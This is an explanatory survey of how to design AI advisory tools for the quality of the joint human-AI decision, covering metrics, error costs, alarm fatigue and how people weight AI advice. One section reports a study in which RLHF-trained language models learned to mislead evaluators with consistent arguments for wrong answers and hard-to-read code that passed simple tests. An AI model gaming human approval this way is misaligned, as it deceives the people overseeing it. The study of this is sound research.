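# Optimising the joint human and AI decision: goals, metrics and when the approach fits

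## What it means to optimise the joint decision

Many AI systems give advice to a person who then makes the decision. Courts consult pretrial risk scores when setting bail, doctors use decision-support software, and managers read assessment scores before hiring. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) give these examples in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* and observe that designers often build such tools as if the advice took effect directly. The designers aim for accurate predictions without considering what the person does with them. Riedl and Weidmann, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, similarly criticise AI benchmarks for typically testing a model in isolation.

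Optimising the joint decision means choosing an AI tool for its joint outcome, which is the quality of the final decisions that the person and the AI make together, measured on a stated metric. The more usual target is standalone accuracy, the share of cases the AI gets right on its own. The tool with the highest standalone accuracy may not have the best joint outcome.

### Two objectives

A case arrives, such as a patient, a job applicant or a claim that may be false. An AI produces an output from the data it has. A person sees that output in some form, adds whatever else they know, and decides. An outcome follows, and a metric scores it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes this cycle and allows the score to include the costs of deciding, such as the person's time. The designer is whoever chooses the model, the advice that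 people see and how cases are split between person and AI.

The person and the AI rarely work from the same information. A hiring manager has talked to the applicant and may know things that aren't in any database, while the software may find patterns in the applicant's data that the manager would miss. If the AI knew everything the person knew and used it better, the best policy would be to always follow the AI, and there would be little to design about the joint decision.

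Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, write the two objectives side by side. Let x be a case, y the truth, m(x) the AI's recommendation and h(x) the judgement the person would reach alone. A loss, ℓ, is a number that measures how bad an error is. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average value of

ℓ( m(x), y )

and joint optimisation looks for the model with the lowest average value of

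ℓ( f(x, m(x), h(x)), y ).

The joint objective adds a response function, f, which links the advice a person sees to the decision they make. If people always followed the AI's recommendation, f would return m(x) and the two objectives would be the same. A designer who optimises an advisory tool for standalone accuracy is in effect assuming that people always follow its advice.

McLaughlin and Spiess split the joint objective into two parts. The first, the triage effect, is what the outcome would be if every recommendation took effect directly and people decided as usual wherever the tool gave none. The second, the response effect, is the gain or loss from people departing from that plan. It is positive when a manager overrides a bad recommendation because of something she learned in the interview, and negative when she rejects a good one.

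A designer with suitable past data can estimate the triage effect. The response effect is harder to estimate because people react to the whole pattern of advice as well as to the recommendation in front of them. A tool that recommends hiring everybody will influence managers differently from one that recommends only a few applicants. Data on how people reacted to an old tool may therefore be of little use for predicting how they will react to a new one.

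### Three baselines

Evaluating an advisory tool requires comparing the quality of decisions made by the person alone, by the AI alone, and by the person with the AI's advice. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared all three for bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. In their randomised trial, the judge received a risk-assessment tool's recommendation at some hearings but not others. The tool never decided alone, so they calculated statistical bounds on how well it would have done.

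Seeing the tool's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% of hearings to about 75%, but did not change the judge's error rate. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge did with or without its advice, and would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended if released. A study that compared only the judge and the tool would have shown that the judge was better, but not whether the advice affected the judge's accuracy.

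The "person alone" baseline should be the decision a person makes when working without the tool altogether. McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish this from the decision a person makes when a tool that usually gives advice gives none. The two can differ because the absence of advice may be informative, or because the person may put more effort into such cases.

When the joint outcome is better than both the person alone and the AI alone, the combination shows complementarity. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, also call this synergy and define it as the final decision being right more often than both the AI and the unaided person. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives an equivalent test, which it credits to Hemmer and colleagues, that the team's loss must be strictly lower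 than both the person's loss alone and the AI's loss alone. In experiments, combinations often miss this standard. Suppose advice lifts a person's accuracy from 70% to 80% while the AI alone would reach 90%. There is no complementarity, although the advice has helped and may be well worth having if the law requires a human decision.

Campagner and colleagues sort cases into eight patterns by whether the person's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were each right or wrong. These patterns show how the joint decision can beat both the person and the AI. If the final decision always follows the person and the AI when they agree, the joint decision beats the AI only if the person overrides it rightly more often than wrongly. Under the same assumption, the joint decision beats the person alone only if the AI's advice corrects a wrong judgement more often than it spoils a right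 one.

All of these cases involve disagreement. A person and an AI that make the same mistakes cannot correct each other, however accurate each is. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes the ideal team as one whose members' mistakes overlap as little as possible. In one of the paper's tasks, the AI's errors matched people's errors much more closely than in the others, and AI assistance brought smaller gains.

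### A worked example with two AIs

Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard. The person, working alone, is right on 95% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones, or 77.5% overall. The designer can choose between two AIs. AI A is right on 92% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones, or 81% overall. AI B is right on 70% of the easy cases and 85% of the hard ones, or 77.5% overall. A designer comparing only standalone accuracy would choose A.

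The joint accuracy depends on what the person does with the advice:

| How the person uses the advice | Joint accuracy with A | Joint accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Always follows it | 81% | 77.5% |
| Follows it on hard cases only | 82.5% | 90% |

In the last row, the person keeps their 95% accuracy on easy cases and gets the AI's accuracy on hard ones. With B, overall accuracy is the average of 95% and 85%, or 90%. B's weakness on easy cases has no effect, because the person doesn't follow its advice there. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, the response effect is 1.5 percentage points for A and 12.5 for B. The difference outweighs B's lower standalone accuracy. If the person always followed the advice, the response effect would be zero and A would lead to more accurate decisions.

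Real behaviour will probably fall between these rows. Suppose the person follows the AI on every hard case and some of the easy ones, and can't tell when it is wrong. B is the better tool until the person follows it on roughly two-thirds of the easy cases, after which A is better.

Amin and colleagues raise a further difficulty for B. In their model, people who feel unsure follow the AI only some of the time, and less often the more it disagrees with them on cases where they feel confident. B is weaker on easy cases and would disagree with people on many of them, so they would follow it less often on hard ones. If the person and each AI make their errors independently, and each case has only two possible answers, A agrees with the person on about 88% of the easy cases and B on 68%. The model uses these figures as the rates at which the person accepts each AI's advice on the hard cases. Joint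 accuracy is then about 82% with A and 86% with B, so B's lead shrinks by a little under half.

The example also assumes that the person knows which cases are hard. Someone who is confident but wrong on hard cases will reject B's advice where it would help most.

### What the designer can change

Choosing B over A changes the model. The designer can go further and train a model for the joint result. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) did this in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* by making the team's expected utility the training target.

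A second option is to change the advice without changing the model. The person might see a probability, a coarse label such as "likely true", or nothing. McLaughlin and Spiess treat giving no recommendation as one of the designer's options. In the example, a person who follows all advice reaches only 77.5% if B's output appears on every case. If it appears only on hard cases, the same person reaches 90%, provided they do as well as before on the easy ones.

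The third option is to split the cases between automation and delegation. Automation means letting the AI's output stand as the decision, with no person involved. Delegation means sending the case to a person, with or without AI advice. A designer who automates the hard cases with B and delegates the easy ones also gets 90%, and this result no longer depends on whether the person follows advice. However, the designer needs permission to automate, which may not be available in bail or medicine. Both this split and the selective display of advice require the designer to know in advance which cases are hard.

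One guide is the AI assessment, the probability the AI gives that a case is positive (that a claim is true, say, or that a disease is present). It is most useful if it is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% turn out positive. For a calibrated assessment x, the chance that automation gets the case right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compares this chance with how often people who see the same assessment classify the case correctly. Cases where automation does better are candidates for automation.

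An AI can be calibrated without being accurate. If 30% of all claims are true, an AI that gives every claim a probability of 30% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish true claims from false ones. A better AI stays calibrated while giving more claims a probability closer to 0% or 100%.

The options affect one another. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which the person chooses which cases to hand to an AI and doesn't review what it does with them. (The paper uses "delegate" in the opposite direction, for the AI that receives the case.) In its example, an AI agent books flights, but users might never let it book business trips, because the right choice depends on company rules and an itinerary that the agent knows little about. The agent's performance on business trips then has no effect on the joint outcome, so the designer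 does better to train it for personal travel, even if it gets worse at business travel. Once the agent has improved, people may start using it for different trips, which changes the best design again.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best AI for such a team can be better than the best standalone AI by an arbitrarily large margin. They do not estimate the gap in practice, but their proof does mean that the gap between A and B is not just a result of the numbers chosen.

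### Where the idea came from

Machine learning research on this question picked up from about 2019. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens when a developer replaces an AI that people have learned to work with. The group's workshop paper of the same year gives the example of a doctor whose AI is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this, so she may start making mistakes she did not make before.

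Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with online workers who labelled objects as defective or not over 150 rounds. Workers could accept the AI's answer or pay to compute the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned them 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost them 16, so they had a reason to learn where the AI failed. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Workers' scores went up when the improved version made no new kinds of error. When it made errors where the old version had been reliable, they scored lower than workers whose AI was not updated. The researchers made the task artificial so that nobody would have expertise in it, but the experiment showed that a more accurate AI can produce a worse joint outcome with real people.

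A year later, the same group turned this into a general argument in its paper on the best teammate, using the analogy of tennis, where the top-ranked player is not necessarily the best doubles partner. A closely related line of research, learning to defer, began slightly earlier with 2018 work by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel on models that pass some cases to a person.

Economists approached the problem through information design, a theory that Kamenica and Gentzkow set out in 2011. It studies a sender who cannot make a decision but can choose what the decision-maker learns. An AI designer whose tool only gives advice is in much the same position. McLaughlin and Spiess combine this view with methods from causal inference, and assume that a recommendation affects the outcome only by changing the person's decision. Agarwal and colleagues take the AI's predictions as given and use information design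 to work out which cases to automate and what to tell people about the rest. Their approach allows for people who misjudge the evidence or put in less effort when an AI is there to help.

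## Choosing the metric to optimise

A designer who chooses between AI A and AI B by each one's joint accuracy with the human treats every error as equally bad, perhaps without noticing. In most settings where an AI gives advice, the two kinds of error have very different consequences. A false negative is a positive case classified as negative, such as a missed cancer. A false positive is a negative case classified as positive, such as a healthy woman called back for tests.

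A tool can look helpful or harmful depending on how much weight the metric gives each type of error. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read them first without a commercial AI system and then, after a six-week gap, with it. With the AI, their accuracy rose from 74% to 80%. They recalled 71 fewer healthy women but missed 23 more cancers. If missing a cancer is worse than about three needless recalls, the AI made the joint outcome worse on these cases.

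The answer also depends on how common positive cases are. If one woman in a hundred had cancer and the AI changed the error rates by the same amounts, it would prevent about 300 needless recalls for each extra cancer missed, and more people might accept that trade. But the changes would probably be different. The radiologists who first read these mammograms, in ordinary screening where cancer is rare, caught 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The radiologists in the study, working without AI, caught 81% and cleared 67%.

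Other standard summary metrics also have built-in weights for different kinds of error. The F1 score combines the share of positive cases found with the share of alarms that are right. In *Deep Learning for Early Breast Cancer Detection on Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI*, three radiologists looked for cancers of 1 cm or less. With AI, their F1 score rose from 0.80 to 0.85, while the share of cancers they found fell from 89.5% to 86.8%. Neither change was statistically significant, but a designer who looked only at F1 would have seen an improvement.

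### Pricing the errors

A designer can set the prices openly by minimising an expected cost:

expected cost = (cost of a false negative × false negatives) + (cost of a false positive × false positives) + cost of human time

Errors here are mistakes in the final decisions, made after the person has seen the AI's advice. To account for human time, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, subtract a fixed amount from the team's score whenever the AI consults a person. In practice, the time a consultation takes varies, partly because of the AI's own errors. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools for the detection* describes a study of brain scans in which the AI's false alarms lengthened the median reading time by 1 minute 14 seconds.

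The costs of the two errors imply a threshold for acting on a single case. Let p be the probability that the case is positive, given everything the person deciding knows. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × (cost of a false negative). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false positive). Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

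If a false negative and a false positive are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which maximises accuracy. If a false negative is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At that threshold, a doctor should recall a patient with a 1 in 15 (about 6.7%) chance of cancer, even though the patient is very probably healthy.

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall, so nobody has to put a sum of money on a missed cancer. Human time has to be measured on the same scale, for example by treating an hour of a radiologist's work as equivalent to some number of needless recalls. The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. If 8% of the cases an AI rates at 4% are positive, a person who relies on the rating and acts only above 4.8% will miss cases that warrant action.

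Giving every false negative the same weight is a simplification. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, the AI led radiologists to miss a net 23 cancers, 15 of which were invasive tumours of 15 mm or less. Missing a small tumour may lose the chance of early treatment, or the next screening round may still catch it in time. How serious such a miss is is a clinical judgement, and a designer who thinks the difference matters can weight these cases separately.

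The penalty assigned to each type of error also affects how much joint optimisation can gain. Wilder and colleagues used 127 slides of lymph node tissue to compare models trained for the team's result with models trained alone. When both types of error carried the same penalty, their two-layer models did about equally well under either kind of training. When the researchers doubled the penalty for a false negative, joint training reduced the total loss by up to 10% in one family of models and 4.8% in another, although the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

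### Joint sensitivity

If false negatives are very harmful, the AI can be set to flag cases at a lower probability so that it misses fewer positive cases. Whether the team also misses fewer depends on what people do with the flags.

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that someone or something catches. Let s be the AI's sensitivity, h1 the chance that the person catches a positive case that the AI has flagged, and h0 the chance that the person catches one it has not flagged. Then

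joint sensitivity = s × h1 + (1 − s) × h0

Suppose the AI flags 90% of positive cases, and the person catches 95% of those with a flag and 50% of those without. Joint sensitivity is 85.5% + 5%, or 90.5%. The designer then lowers the flagging threshold, which raises the AI's sensitivity to 96% but also produces more false alarms (flags on negative cases), and people may start to take flags less seriously.

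| | s | h1 | h0 | Joint sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Lower threshold, same response to flags | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.932 |
| Lower threshold, flags taken less seriously | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.836 |

In the last row, the AI misses 40 of every 1,000 positive cases instead of 100, but the team misses 164 instead of 95. The margin for error is small, because the lower threshold does more harm than good once h1 falls below about 92%. An extra flag on a positive case helps only if the person would otherwise have missed it, so raising AI sensitivity by six points raises joint sensitivity by less than three, even when people respond as before. A drop in h1, however, affects nearly every positive case.

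The value of h0 can also change. It differs from the person's sensitivity without the tool, partly because the cases an AI misses may be unusually hard. If people in the first row came to rely on the AI to find positive cases, and h0 fell from 0.50 to 0.20, joint sensitivity would drop to 0.875.

The joint false-positive rate follows the same pattern. It is the AI's false-alarm rate times the chance that the person acts on a false alarm, plus the share of negative cases the AI doesn't flag times the chance that the person acts without a flag. In *The message matters*, an experiment on searching for rare cancers, participants raised more false alarms when the aid signalled a cancer. People who grow sceptical of flags will act on fewer false alarms, but they may also reject more correct flags.

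Al-Bazzaz and colleagues show how much the joint figure can differ from the AI's. The AI alone caught 69% of the cancers, the radiologists alone 81%, and the radiologists with the AI 75%. After seeing the AI's output, individual readers changed 168 decisions from positive to negative, 57 of them on cancers, and 6 from negative to positive. This looks like a fall in h0, although the AI's threshold was set for ordinary screening and might be poorly suited to a set with so many cancers.

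### Alarm fatigue and complacency

Designers of safety systems often set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how this usually makes most alarms false, so operators lose trust and respond more slowly or not at all. Researchers call this alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect.

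*Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of the security research centre CASRA, describes a test in which airport screeners examined X-ray images of cabin bags with help from one of three simulated explosives detectors. One detector caught 86% of explosives and raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags. Another caught 60% and raised false alarms on 5%. Screeners treated the bag as dangerous on 28% of the first detector's alarms and 48% of the second's.

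Those percentages mix correct alarms with false ones, so they aren't values of h1. The correct alarms on bare explosives are a better guide. Bare explosives are hard to recognise because they lack the wires and detonator of a complete bomb, and screeners ignored about half of the 86% detector's correct alarms on them, which puts h1 near 0.5. The screeners caught fewer of these explosives than the detector would have if every alarm had led to a search.

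The screeners' compliance closely matched the share of alarms that were correct, which was about 30% for the first detector and 50% for the second. Matching compliance to that share is a poor rule when missing a bomb is far worse than opening a bag. Even if missing a bomb is only 20 times as bad as an unnecessary search, a bag whose alarm has a 30% chance of being correct should be searched, unless the screener's own inspection of the image lowers the probability below 4.8%. CASRA recommends telling screeners to send every bag that triggers an alarm for a second search whenever fewer than half of the alarms are correct.

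Alarm fatigue may be worse at a working checkpoint. Simulated explosives, which airports use to test their screeners, appear in about 1–2% of images there. At that rate, only 4–8% of the first detector's alarms would be correct.

Hospitals have a milder version of the problem. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* estimates that 40–50% of AI alerts for brain haemorrhage are false in emergency departments where few patients have one. Of the 65 radiologists surveyed in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 12 thought false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. The radiologists may act differently when reading scans than their survey answers suggest.

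More false alarms do not always reduce compliance. In the driving experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings from both the more reliable system and the less reliable one. The paper also cites other simulator studies in which compliance hardly varied with the false-alarm rate. The fall in h1 is common enough that a designer should expect it, but they have to measure its size.

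Complacency is the opposite danger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the size of the effect may be different in clinics.

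Reducing complacency can lower h1. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who saw the aid's marks alongside the mammogram missed 6% of the cancers it had marked correctly, while people who searched first and then saw the marks missed 11%. Yet those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall, with no more false alarms, so they must have done better where the aid gave no correct mark. Choosing between the two arrangements by h1 alone would therefore have led to more missed cancers.

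### Setting a price or a limit

A designer can minimise false negatives within a fixed number of recalls or searches, instead of assigning a weight to each type of error. If the probabilities are calibrated, this means ranking the cases by probability and acting on the most probable ones until reaching the limit.

The two approaches can favour different tools. Suppose 150 of 10,000 bags contain simulated explosives and every alarm automatically leads to a search. The 86% detector finds 129 of the explosives and raises 1,970 false alarms, while the 60% detector finds 90 and raises about 490. The 86% detector therefore finds 39 more explosives but causes about 1,480 more needless searches, or 38 for each additional explosive. Anyone who thinks missing an explosive is worse than 38 needless searches will prefer it. However, CASRA considers it impractical to search 20% of bags but thinks airports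 could resolve alarms on 5% without extra staff, and only the 60% detector is usable under that limit.

A limit on recalls makes sense when capacity is fixed, or when the people involved cannot agree on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false positive. The limit still implies a ratio between the two harms. If a clinic fills its last recall slot with a patient whose probability of disease is 10%, it is treating a false negative as nine times as bad as a false positive. On a busier day the last slot might go to a patient at 20%, and the implied ratio would drop to four. Staff may find such swings hard to defend when they see them written down, and if the implied ratio persistently differs from the one they believe in, that is an argument for more capacity.

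The limit should apply to people's final decisions. In CASRA's study, screeners using the 86% detector cleared most of its false alarms, and their final false-positive rate was similar to that of screeners using the other detectors. A cap on the AI's alarms would have excluded this detector for overloading the search area, but the actual problem was that screeners also dismissed correct alarms. Breast-screening trials report cancers found and women recalled separately, so a health service can apply its own weighting or its own limit.

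### Whose costs count

The person making the decision may not weigh errors the way the designer does. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who suffers an extra personal loss for being wrong after overruling the tool. For example, a judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain may face a backlash if the defendant reoffends. A judge who followed the tool could defend the decision by pointing to its advice.

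An extra penalty for wrongly overriding the AI changes the doctor's threshold for recalling a patient. With penalties of 20 for a missed cancer and 1 for a needless recall, the threshold is a 1/21, or about 4.8%, chance of cancer. If she expects a further penalty of 4 for recalling a healthy patient against the AI's advice, because she would have to justify the expense, her threshold rises to 5/25, or 20%. She will then send home a patient to whom she gives a 15% chance of cancer, although the designer would want that patient recalled. If instead the AI advises a recall and she expects a further penalty of 20 for wrongly refusing, her threshold falls to 1/41, or about 2.4%.

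In both cases the doctor moves towards the AI's recommendation and makes less use of what she alone knows. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a designer can recover part of the loss by giving the recommendation that carries a penalty for overruling less often, or by giving none when the AI is unsure. Their argument is theoretical, and they base the penalty on audits and research on loss aversion but don't measure it. If they are right, the response function should include the doctor's fear of blame, but the metric should not. A hospital might also do more good by changing how it reviews overrides than by retraining the model.

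Conflicts also arise over radiologists' time. Clearing false alerts is tedious for the radiologist, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed haemorrhage. In the survey of 65 radiologists, about a third agreed that the extra time spent on false alerts outweighed the tool's benefits. A hospital that gives false negatives a high weight might disagree and keep the tool, but it would still have to account for how those radiologists will respond to its alerts.

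A change to the AI can improve joint sensitivity overall but reduce it for some patients. Suppose 90% of patients belong to one group, in which the AI's sensitivity is 0.95, and 10% to another, in which it is 0.75. The disease is equally common in both groups, and in each the human detects 95% of the cases the AI flags (h1 = 0.95) and 50% of those it misses (h0 = 0.50). Joint sensitivity is then about 93% in the larger group, 84% in the smaller one and 91.9% overall. If a new version of the AI has a sensitivity of 0.97 in the larger group and 0.65 in the smaller, joint sensitivity rises to 92.2% overall but falls to 79% in the smaller group.

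A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum for each group or by giving extra weight to errors in the smaller one. Either choice may worsen the overall figure. Checking the AI's error rates by group isn't enough, because people might respond differently to its flags depending on the patient. The same error can also harm some patients more than others. A day of needless tests, for example, does more harm to someone who loses a day's pay.

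### Proxies for the joint outcome

True outcomes may take years to observe, and some can never be observed. For example, nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Designers therefore often use a measure that is easier to obtain, but a tool tuned to that measure can make the joint outcome worse.

One such shortcut is to count only the errors that the AI is meant to prevent. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, gave airport screeners one of three versions of a simulated explosives detector. The versions differed in where their false alarms fell, but each correctly flagged 75% of the bombs. Screeners found 90–93% of bombs with each version, so a metric limited to bombs would have shown almost no difference between them. However, screeners missed more knives when some or all of the false alarms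 fell on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, with a gap of about 8 percentage points between versions.

Adherence, the rate at which people follow the AI, is easy to log but is a poor measure of decision quality. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two people each follow it 80 times. One follows all the right answers, rejects all the wrong ones, and gets every case right. The other follows all 20 wrong answers and only 60 of the right ones, and gets 60 cases right. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, avoids this problem by separately measuring how often people accept incorrect cues and how often they reject correct ones. In the Dane County bail trial, the tool made the judge agree with it more often but did not change the error rate.

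Speed is a benefit, and the cost formula already includes it, but it is a bad stand-in for quality. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, the average time to double-read a mammogram fell from 21 seconds to 13 with the AI. That saved about 100 minutes over the whole set, but the radiologists also missed 23 more cancers. Whether the saved time and avoided recalls were worth the missed cancers depends on the cost assigned to each, and a report of a 38% cut in reading time would leave that question out.

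User approval may be the most tempting proxy for makers of language models, because they can train on it directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affected people's ability to judge the answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program it had written, and they earned more for judging correctly.

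Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also judged more of the wrong outputs to be right. On the question-answering task, the share rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another. On programming, it rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators had not become careless, since they still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

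Wen and colleagues used models of about seven billion parameters, which are weak by current standards, and gave their evaluators little time. The size of the effect could be quite different for today's models or for experts without a deadline. The researchers also trained models with rewards for correctness instead of approval. Those models did become more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often.

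## How people respond to AI advice

A designer can calculate the AI's standalone accuracy from its past outputs and the true answers. Calculating the joint outcome also requires a response function, which can only come from data on people. The values h1 and h0 in the formula for joint sensitivity are a simple response function for advice given as a flag. When the advice is a probability, the function has to give a decision for every combination of the AI's assessment and what the person already thinks.

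### The Grether rule

Economists often describe this combination with a rule from work by David Grether in 1980. It uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The rule is

log-odds of the final belief = b × log-odds of the AI assessment + c × log-odds of the person's own signal

The person's own signal is the probability they would assign from their own evidence, before seeing any advice. The weights b and c describe how strongly they react to the AI's advice and to their own evidence, respectively. If the two sources are independent and positive cases are as common as negative ones, the Bayesian benchmark is b = c = 1. A b below 1 means the person under-responds to the AI, and a c above 1 means they are overconfident in their own evidence.

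When positive cases are rare, the rule needs a correction. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and neither the doctor nor the AI finds evidence for or against it in a particular patient. Both correctly estimate 10%, but adding their log-odds gives about 1%, because the sum counts the base rate twice. The full version of the rule avoids this by subtracting the base rate's log-odds from the AI's before adding.

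### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimated the weights for radiologists, using an experiment they first reported in 2023. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. They independently varied whether the radiologist saw predictions from CheXpert, an AI model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, and whether the radiologist saw the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert does not use. For each possible finding, the radiologist gave a probability on a slider and said whether to treat or follow up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the truth.

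The AI, CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, cut their average error by 4%. A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' unaided reports with the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than the AI alone.

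To estimate b and c, the researchers needed the same radiologist's opinion of the same case with and without advice. A group of 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier advice. Another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The estimates were b = 0.26 and c = 0.88. (A later study by some of the same economists quotes c as 0.87, the value in the calculations below.)

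With a weight of 0.26, a radiologist treats an AI assessment of 90% as a Bayesian would treat one of 64%. Asking for opinions of the AI would not have revealed this, since only 16% of the radiologists called it inaccurate. They had seen 50 examples of its output before starting. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Overruling an AI that is probably right

Agarwal and colleagues fitted the same rule in a study of lay people who checked factual claims with assessments from the language model GPT-4o. Participants gave the AI's assessments nearly their full weight (b = 0.8) but gave their own evidence far too much weight (c = 1.6).

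The table shows what the two sets of weights imply when positive and negative cases are equally common.

| | Bayesian | Radiologist | Fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief when own signal is 20% and the AI gives 50% | 20% | 23% | 10% |
| Belief when own signal is 50% and the AI gives 90% | 90% | 64% | 85% |
| Belief when own signal is 20% and the AI gives 90% | 69% | 35% | 39% |
| AI assessment needed to reach 50% when own signal is 20% | 80% | 99% | 94% |

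In the third row, the log-odds are 2.20 for the AI assessment and −1.39 for the person's own signal. The Bayesian adds them to get 0.81, a probability of 69%. The radiologist gets 0.26 × 2.20 − 0.87 × 1.39 = −0.64, or 35%, and the fact-checker gets 0.8 × 2.20 − 1.6 × 1.39 = −0.46, or 39%. If they act on anything above 50%, both wrongly overrule the AI.

Fact-checkers and radiologists do so for different reasons, as the first two rows show. A fact-checker with no opinion of their own nearly accepts the AI assessment, while a radiologist in the same position moves only from 50% to 64%. Fact-checkers are instead overconfident in their own evidence, which they read as a probability of 10% when it supports 20%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise fact-checkers' accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it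 by 0.1. Training on how good the AI is would therefore do little for fact-checkers, though it might help radiologists.

The radiology and fact-checking studies suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This is a hypothesis, because the studies also differ in task, AI and method. The radiology estimates treat the radiologist's unaided report as their own signal, while the fact-checking estimates first adjust people's reports to be calibrated. An overconfident radiologist could therefore have a c (the weight on their own signal) near 1 just by being equally overconfident with and without the AI. The radiology researchers say their results hold up when they calibrate the reports, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

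The threshold for acting determines whether a wrong belief leads to a wrong decision. The radiologists' follow-up choices implied that a false positive was about half as bad as a false negative, which puts the threshold at 33%. At that threshold, the radiologist and the fact-checker in the third row would still act, even though their beliefs are far too low.

The fact-checking weights were also estimated from people's responses to a 2024 model that showed them only a probability. Current models are more accurate and usually give reasons, and people may respond differently to an argument than to a number. In Wen and colleagues' study, for instance, evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training made the model's arguments more consistent. A designer who switches from showing a probability to showing a written answer should expect to estimate people's response again.

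### Correlation neglect

Under-response explains only part of what the radiologists did. Someone who gives the AI too little weight, but otherwise reasons correctly, adjusts their judgement in the right direction but not far enough, so advice can still only help them. But the radiologists did worse with advice when the AI was uncertain, and when they had been confident without it that nothing was wrong.

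Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's evidence as independent of one's own when the two overlap. Here both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each arrive at 80% because of the same shadow. The radiologist should stay at 80%, but one who counts the shadow twice ends up at 94%. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the similar example of a physician who adds in test results that the AI has already used, and they prove that informative advice can make such a person's decisions worse.

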